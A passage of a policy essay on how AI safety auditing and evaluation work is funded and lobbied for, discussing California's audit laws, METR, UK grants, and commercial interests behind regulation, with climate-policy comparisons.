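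Dan Firger, the climate-finance adviser, puts more weight on standards. In ImpactAlpha he advises investors to pay for "good enough" definitions and ways of measuring risk rather than wait for a complete reporting framework. He also wants them to learn from the backlash against climate investing, which he blames partly on campaigns that drifted from financial risk into wider social causes. He recommends arguing from the effect on a company's value.

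An argument about a developer's own value works well for risks such as a data leak or a lawsuit, but it leaves out the harm to everyone else. Pension funds that own shares in thousands of companies may be a better audience, because an AI catastrophe would damage much of what they own.

The Assembly analysis supports Firger's emphasis on standards. It concludes that earlier audit requirements failed mainly because California had no framework for deciding who could audit AI and by what rules, and much less because legislators lacked interest. The state has since passed laws to build that framework. If the analysis is right, California's next attempt to mandate audits should be more likely to succeed.

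The case for non-profits is that paying customers distort the work. None of the main organisations argues that companies should stay out of the field, but METR partly follows this reasoning by refusing developers' money. It can still work inside a developer, since Anthropic is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has also called for funding to help new evaluators get started.

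Grants can also pay for research that has no buyer. The UK AI Security Institute has raised £27 million for its Alignment Project and chosen the first 60 recipients. The backers include Ralston's Safe AI Fund.

For a donor with $2 million to spend, the best first step is probably to fund better tests and train people to run them. Training matters because more donations won't help a non-profit much if it can't hire, as METR has found. Regulators, private customers and a fund that promises to buy safety products would all need both the tests and the people, and the work would keep much of its value even if no mandate came. Policy work comes next, if the donor thinks the proposed audits would find real problems. Buying shares in a safety company makes most sense when the company has some private customers but still can't raise enough money elsewhere.

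### Lobbying for your own customers

Mike Kubzansky, the former head of Omidyar Network, is setting up a fund for safety companies, with a policy arm to represent investors in Washington, according to ImpactAlpha. This partly solves the problem of who pays for policy work. But the investors could profit from a law that requires many audits, even if the audits find little, and from licensing rules that keep out new competitors.

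Tesla did something similar in 2021, when it asked a federal appeals court to restore a higher fine for carmakers that miss the fuel-economy standard. The outgoing Trump administration had delayed the higher fine, and the government restored it in 2022. The higher fine made Tesla's credits more valuable, but it also gave carmakers a stronger reason to sell efficient cars.

Some supporters of California's auditor laws also had a commercial interest. The Assembly analysis lists Eticas, which audits algorithms, among the supporters of SB 813. Omidyar Network also wrote in favour of the bill, praising its "market-based" approach, but its letter is not evidence that it hoped to profit.

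Anthropic and OpenAI, which would buy audits rather than sell them, also backed both laws, according to KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité*. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the California bills but changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He also says that frontier safety rules should cover only a handful of well-funded developers and exempt startups.

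A large developer can still benefit from rules that its rivals find harder to afford. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stronger security while models are in development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, said this could create a "moat" around established companies, but added that the protections might be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that young companies often can't absorb compliance costs that large ones can.

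The usual reply is that such laws rarely pass without support from somebody who expects to profit. The economist Bruce Yandle argued in 1983 that regulation often succeeds when campaigners with a moral aim and businesses with a financial one want the same rule. He called them Baptists and bootleggers, because both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays.

A good climate example is the American law of December 2020 that cuts the production and import of hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, by 85% over about 15 years. Honeywell and Chemours, which make replacements for these gases, lobbied for it. Their support probably made a significant difference, since a Republican Senate passed the law and President Trump signed it, although neither had much interest in climate policy.

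The evidence from California is weaker. OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, the day Newsom signed them. The legislature had already passed both bills, so the endorsement can't have won any votes. The support of AI companies may have mattered more in Illinois, where legislators knew before the governor signed that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a yearly audit.

Supplier lobbying is riskier for audits than for refrigerants because a laboratory can measure how much a gas warms the planet, but legislators can't easily tell whether an auditor's favourite method finds dangerous models. Legislators could ask auditors and their investors to support rules that might cost them business, such as letting the state assign auditors and test them with planted flaws. Investors who campaign for a mandate should publish which safety companies they own.
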